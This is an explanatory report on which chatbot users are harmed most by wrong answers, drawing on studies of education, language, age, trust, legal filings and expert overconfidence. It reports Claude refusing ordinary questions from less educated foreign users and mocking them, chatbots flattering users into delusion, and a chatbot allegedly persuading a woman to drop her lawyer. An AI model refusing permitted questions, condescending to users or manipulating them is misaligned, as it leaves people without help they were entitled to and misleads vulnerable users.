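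On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. The pattern was weaker on the science questions, where Claude did significantly worse for less educated users but GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance. A highly educated user from Iran got less accurate answers from Claude, but not from the other two models.

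Claude also declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama almost never refused anyone. Claude told one user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones.

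Accuracy here means the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, so the extra refusals alone could have lowered Claude's score by up to seven percentage points. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it doesn't give them false information.

The biographies are the study's main weakness. A language model wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies tend towards caricature and may exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their village and schooling. The models are also old. Companies had replaced all three by the time the work appeared at a conference in early 2026, when MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* still described them as "leading AI models".

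### Tests with newer models and real conversations

Later work suggests that the effect is much smaller when a model must infer who is asking. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of biographies. Their writers had stated their own education, age, religion and other traits. The researchers added a question with something at stake to the end of each conversation, such as whether to see a doctor or what salary to ask for, and compared the answers from three open models, including Qwen 3.6.

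The models changed their answers to at most 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no questions from one group to another. Education was among the traits that made the least difference. The topic of the earlier conversation mattered far more. The share of "yes" answers could differ by as much as 50 percentage points between two individual conversations.

One likely reason is that the models couldn't tell who was educated. When the researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess people's education from a conversation, it did no better than chance. It was somewhat better at judging their English.

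This doesn't quite overturn the earlier result. The study's questions asked for advice and had no agreed right answer, so it can show that two groups got different advice but not that one got false information. But it does suggest that the biographies produced much of the earlier effect. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, support that reading. They gave seven models the same facts about a user's age, gender or race in six different ways, and explicit statements produced stronger bias than hints in a conversation did. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports a similar problem. Names and explicit descriptions shifted models' answers in much the same way (correlation about 0.84), but past conversations matched the other cues less well (about 0.7). Neither of these two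 studies varied users' education.

Chatbot memory could bring the problem back. A stored note such as "left school at 16" closely resembles the biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used, and they raise this concern about ChatGPT's memory. A good test would give current models realistic stored notes and ask them factual questions with known answers.

### Fluency and language

The way a user writes can affect a model's replies even if the model guesses nothing about the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate each of a set of real Chinese-language requests for help with writing into English at several levels of fluency, then scored the replies of 34 open models. Fluency had several dimensions, such as vocabulary and spelling, each with four levels. Raising one dimension by one level improved the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on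 a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

So a person with weak English gets a somewhat weaker answer, roughly as if they were using a smaller model. Part of this may be unavoidable, because one of the dimensions was how fully the request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives any helper less information. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but they did mirror poor organisation and limited vocabulary, which is unfortunate for someone who wanted help with those things. Another language model gave the scores, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. The scores measured the quality of writing help, not how often the replies were false.

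Whether chatbots do worse in languages other than English depends on the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on engineering questions in Persian and English. No model did more than 2.5 percentage points better in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very slightly better in Persian. Although average scores were similar, models often got a question right in one language and wrong in the other. In the news audit by Suzgun and colleagues, by contrast, every model did worst in Hindi. The gap between a model's best and worst language was 8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 13 for GPT-5.

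Exam questions test the knowledge a model gained in training, but a chatbot's answer about the day's news depends on the sources it finds. Most errors in the news audit came from failed searches, so Hindi speakers may be at a disadvantage mainly because the chatbots find fewer good sources for them. If so, giving models more knowledge in training won't do much to close the gap.

### Children and teenagers

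Many young people use AI chatbots. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, published a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 that was meant to be nationally representative. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds and more than a third of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). By age 13 the share was nearly three-quarters, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*.

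These figures matter for the safeguards that companies and lawmakers have designed for minors. A nine-year-old on a service for over-13s has probably given a false age or used a parent's account. California's law on companion chatbots requires reminders only for users the company knows are minors, so the youngest children may be the least likely to see them.

It is harder to tell how many young people confide in chatbots. Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026) reports that four out of five teenagers use them for schoolwork and emotional support, but this figure combines two very different uses. Chatterjee also reports a link between how children use chatbots and their mental health, though either could be affecting the other. A child who already feels anxious has more reason to talk to a chatbot about it.

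Teenagers also rely on chatbots for facts. About one in five in the United States regularly get news from them, according to Pew figures cited by the MIT Media Lab. Surveys like these show that young people are exposed, but not that a 14-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to believe a wrong answer. Nearly all the trials of emotional use recruited adults.

### Who trusts chatbots

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63% and 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information on subjects such as health, elections and the law. Regular use was by far the best predictor of trust. People who used a chatbot at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots that other respondents had. If half of the other respondents trusted chatbots, four times the odds would mean that 80% of regular users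 did.

The study did not find that education predicted trust. Older people were slightly more trusting about elections, health and legal matters, with 12% to 14% higher odds for each decade of age. Among regular users, younger people and women were more likely to seek personal and emotional support from a chatbot, while having a degree made no significant difference. The sample came from an online panel whose members are mostly comfortable with technology, so it provides little evidence about people who struggle with it.

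The link between use and trust may exist because using chatbots makes people trust them more, or just because people who distrust chatbots don't use them. An experiment in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) is weak evidence against the first explanation. Only 12% of its 74 older participants had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of its 56 younger ones, yet the two groups trusted AI about equally. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust.

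### Who accepts a wrong answer

Trust is a problem only when the chatbot is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and showed a chatbot's answer next to each. Three of the answers were wrong by design. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

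Whether people checked an answer depended more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether an answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

When the chatbot was wrong, people with above-average chatbot literacy (one standard deviation above the mean) had about 1.5 times the odds of a correct answer. Greater trust in chatbots lowered the odds by about 30%. Feeling familiar with the topic lowered them by about 35%, evidently because people thought they knew things that they didn't.

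Regular users scored higher on both literacy and trust. Experience therefore seems to teach people how chatbots fail and also make them more comfortable relying on chatbots. This may explain why frequent AI users resisted a persuasive chatbot better in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, even though regular users in the British survey were much more trusting.

Opening ordinary websites to check answers did not make participants more accurate, partly because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. The study also relied on participants' own ratings of their chatbot literacy. Two-thirds of them had degrees, so the study provides limited evidence about people with little education.

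Warnings also affect users differently. In an experiment on health questions, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining the risks lowered trust in chatbots by nearly half a standard deviation. Participants who knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on it, while those who knew less lost more trust and gained no such confidence. The less knowledgeable participants may be safer if they trusted chatbots too much before, but they have not learned which answers to doubt.

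### Lawyers and people without one

Courts provide an unusual record of what happens when skilled and unskilled people use chatbots for the same task. Chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents, and a judge or opponent who looks one up will find that it doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

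Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers.

The proportion of cases from each group has hardly changed as the totals have grown. A year earlier, the American entries included 160 cases from people without a lawyer and 114 from lawyers, according to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. Both totals grew about fivefold over the next twelve months, while the press covered these cases heavily and bar associations warned their members.

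These numbers can't show which group runs the greater risk, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. They do show that a law degree and a professional duty to check sources are not enough to prevent false citations, even though every lawyer has been trained to look up a citation and doing so takes minutes.

Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in the 114 lawyers' cases had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. This is partly to be expected, because most American law firms are small. But large firms also have junior lawyers and librarians who check a brief before it goes out, and this may protect their partners more than skill does.

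Some people repeat a chatbot's invention without having chosen to use one. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a case that did not exist. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report, says the reference apparently came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

The problem may now be shrinking. Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and doesn't regard the total as large. It is small compared with the tens of millions of cases American courts receive each year, but his database includes only the fabrications that somebody caught and a court discussed. The counts for recent quarters may also rise as he finds more decisions.

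Chatbots may keep making subtler legal mistakes after they stop inventing cases. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions a higher court had set aside. A layperson can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but it takes a lawyer to spot a needless concession. Legal training may therefore start to matter more as these errors replace invented cases.

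### Experts who overrate themselves

Researchers, like lawyers, have cited sources that don't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers from NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. Those papers were only about 1% of the 4,841 it scanned, and a false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. But the researchers who wrote them know how language models work as well as anyone, and several expert reviewers had read each paper without objecting.

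People can misjudge their own performance, which helps explain how this happens. In early 2025, the research group METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. METR has since reported that newer tools probably do save time, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is still informative because they were experts doing familiar work on their own projects.

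In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points better than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

A longer study by the MIT Media Lab suggests that people may also not notice their skills declining. It followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and images were real. With a chatbot's help, they were 21% more accurate. By the fourth week, they had become 15% worse at the task without the chatbot, yet about a quarter of them felt they had improved. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable.

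In *The Decision to Verify*, chatbot literacy helped people reject wrong answers, whereas in the study by Fernandes and colleagues it was associated with less accurate self-assessment. These findings are compatible, because someone may be better than average at catching a chatbot's mistakes and still catch fewer than they think.

### The third-person effect

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison gave the name "third-person effect" to people's tendency to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging Black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men, and the army withdrew their unit the next day. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had swayed the soldiers, but the leaflets had evidently alarmed the white officers. Many later surveys have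 found the same tendency with advertising, news and political campaigns.

The effect is a reason to distrust the intuition that chatbots hurt only gullible people. Nearly everyone will find that intuition plausible, including many people whom a chatbot has misled, because people who believe a falsehood don't realize it is false. Researchers therefore need to measure who is at risk rather than rely on intuition.

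Yet people who think they are safer than average may well be right. Suppose that 5% of users face ten times the risk of everyone else, and that the ordinary risk is 1 in 1,000. Among a million users:

- 50,000 are at high risk, and 500 of them come to harm;
- 950,000 are at ordinary risk, and 950 of them come to harm.

The high-risk 5% of users suffer 500 of the 1,450 injuries, or about 34%. The other 95% have a risk of 1 in 1,000, below the average of 1.45 in 1,000, but they still suffer about two-thirds of the harm. The high-risk group would suffer half the harm if their risk were 19 times as high as everyone else's.

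This sum does not account for how severe each injury is. If the 500 include most of the deaths and hospital admissions, while the 950 are mostly people who made a poor purchase, a company might reasonably protect the smaller group first.

### Severity and recovery

A tenfold risk sounds extreme, but modest disadvantages can add up to one. Suppose that a group is 1.8 times as likely as other users to receive a bad reply, 1.8 times as likely to believe it, 1.8 times as likely to be injured if they act on it, and 1.8 times as likely to have nobody step in. If these factors multiply, the group's overall risk of lasting harm is

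1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 10.5

times as high. A study that examined any one of the steps would find a difference that looks manageable.

Illness appears to raise both the chance of getting a bad reply and the chance of being hurt by one. In tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots gave worse replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania than to healthy ones, and bad advice about reducing a seizure medicine can injure only someone who takes one. More than half of the users who told the Human Line Project they had been harmed had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though nobody compared them with unharmed users.

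Milder effects seem to depend much less on who the user is, as Cheng and colleagues found with flattery. In a simulation, even a rational user can enter a delusional spiral. Some of the people at highest risk, such as those in a first episode of psychosis, don't know that they are vulnerable.

How well people recover depends partly on money and on who is around to help. Courts mostly give lawyers who cite invented cases a warning or a modest penalty. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. A lawyer can usually apologise, correct the filing and carry on, though the client may suffer for the lawyer's mistake.

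Someone without a lawyer may lose their case because of a chatbot's mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported that US courts had fined at least 24 such people over their use of AI, one of them more than $66,000. Charlotin cautions that many of them were also persistent nuisance litigants, so citing invented cases was only part of the reason for the fines. The article also describes a lawsuit in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer, the person best placed to correct the chatbot's mistakes, and reopen a disability settlement.

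Emotional harm can lead a user to withdraw from friends and family, who are the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. A general warning may not persuade such a user. After reading about the risks, participants in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* changed their minds about using a chatbot for some medical questions, but they still preferred one to a search engine for emotional companionship.
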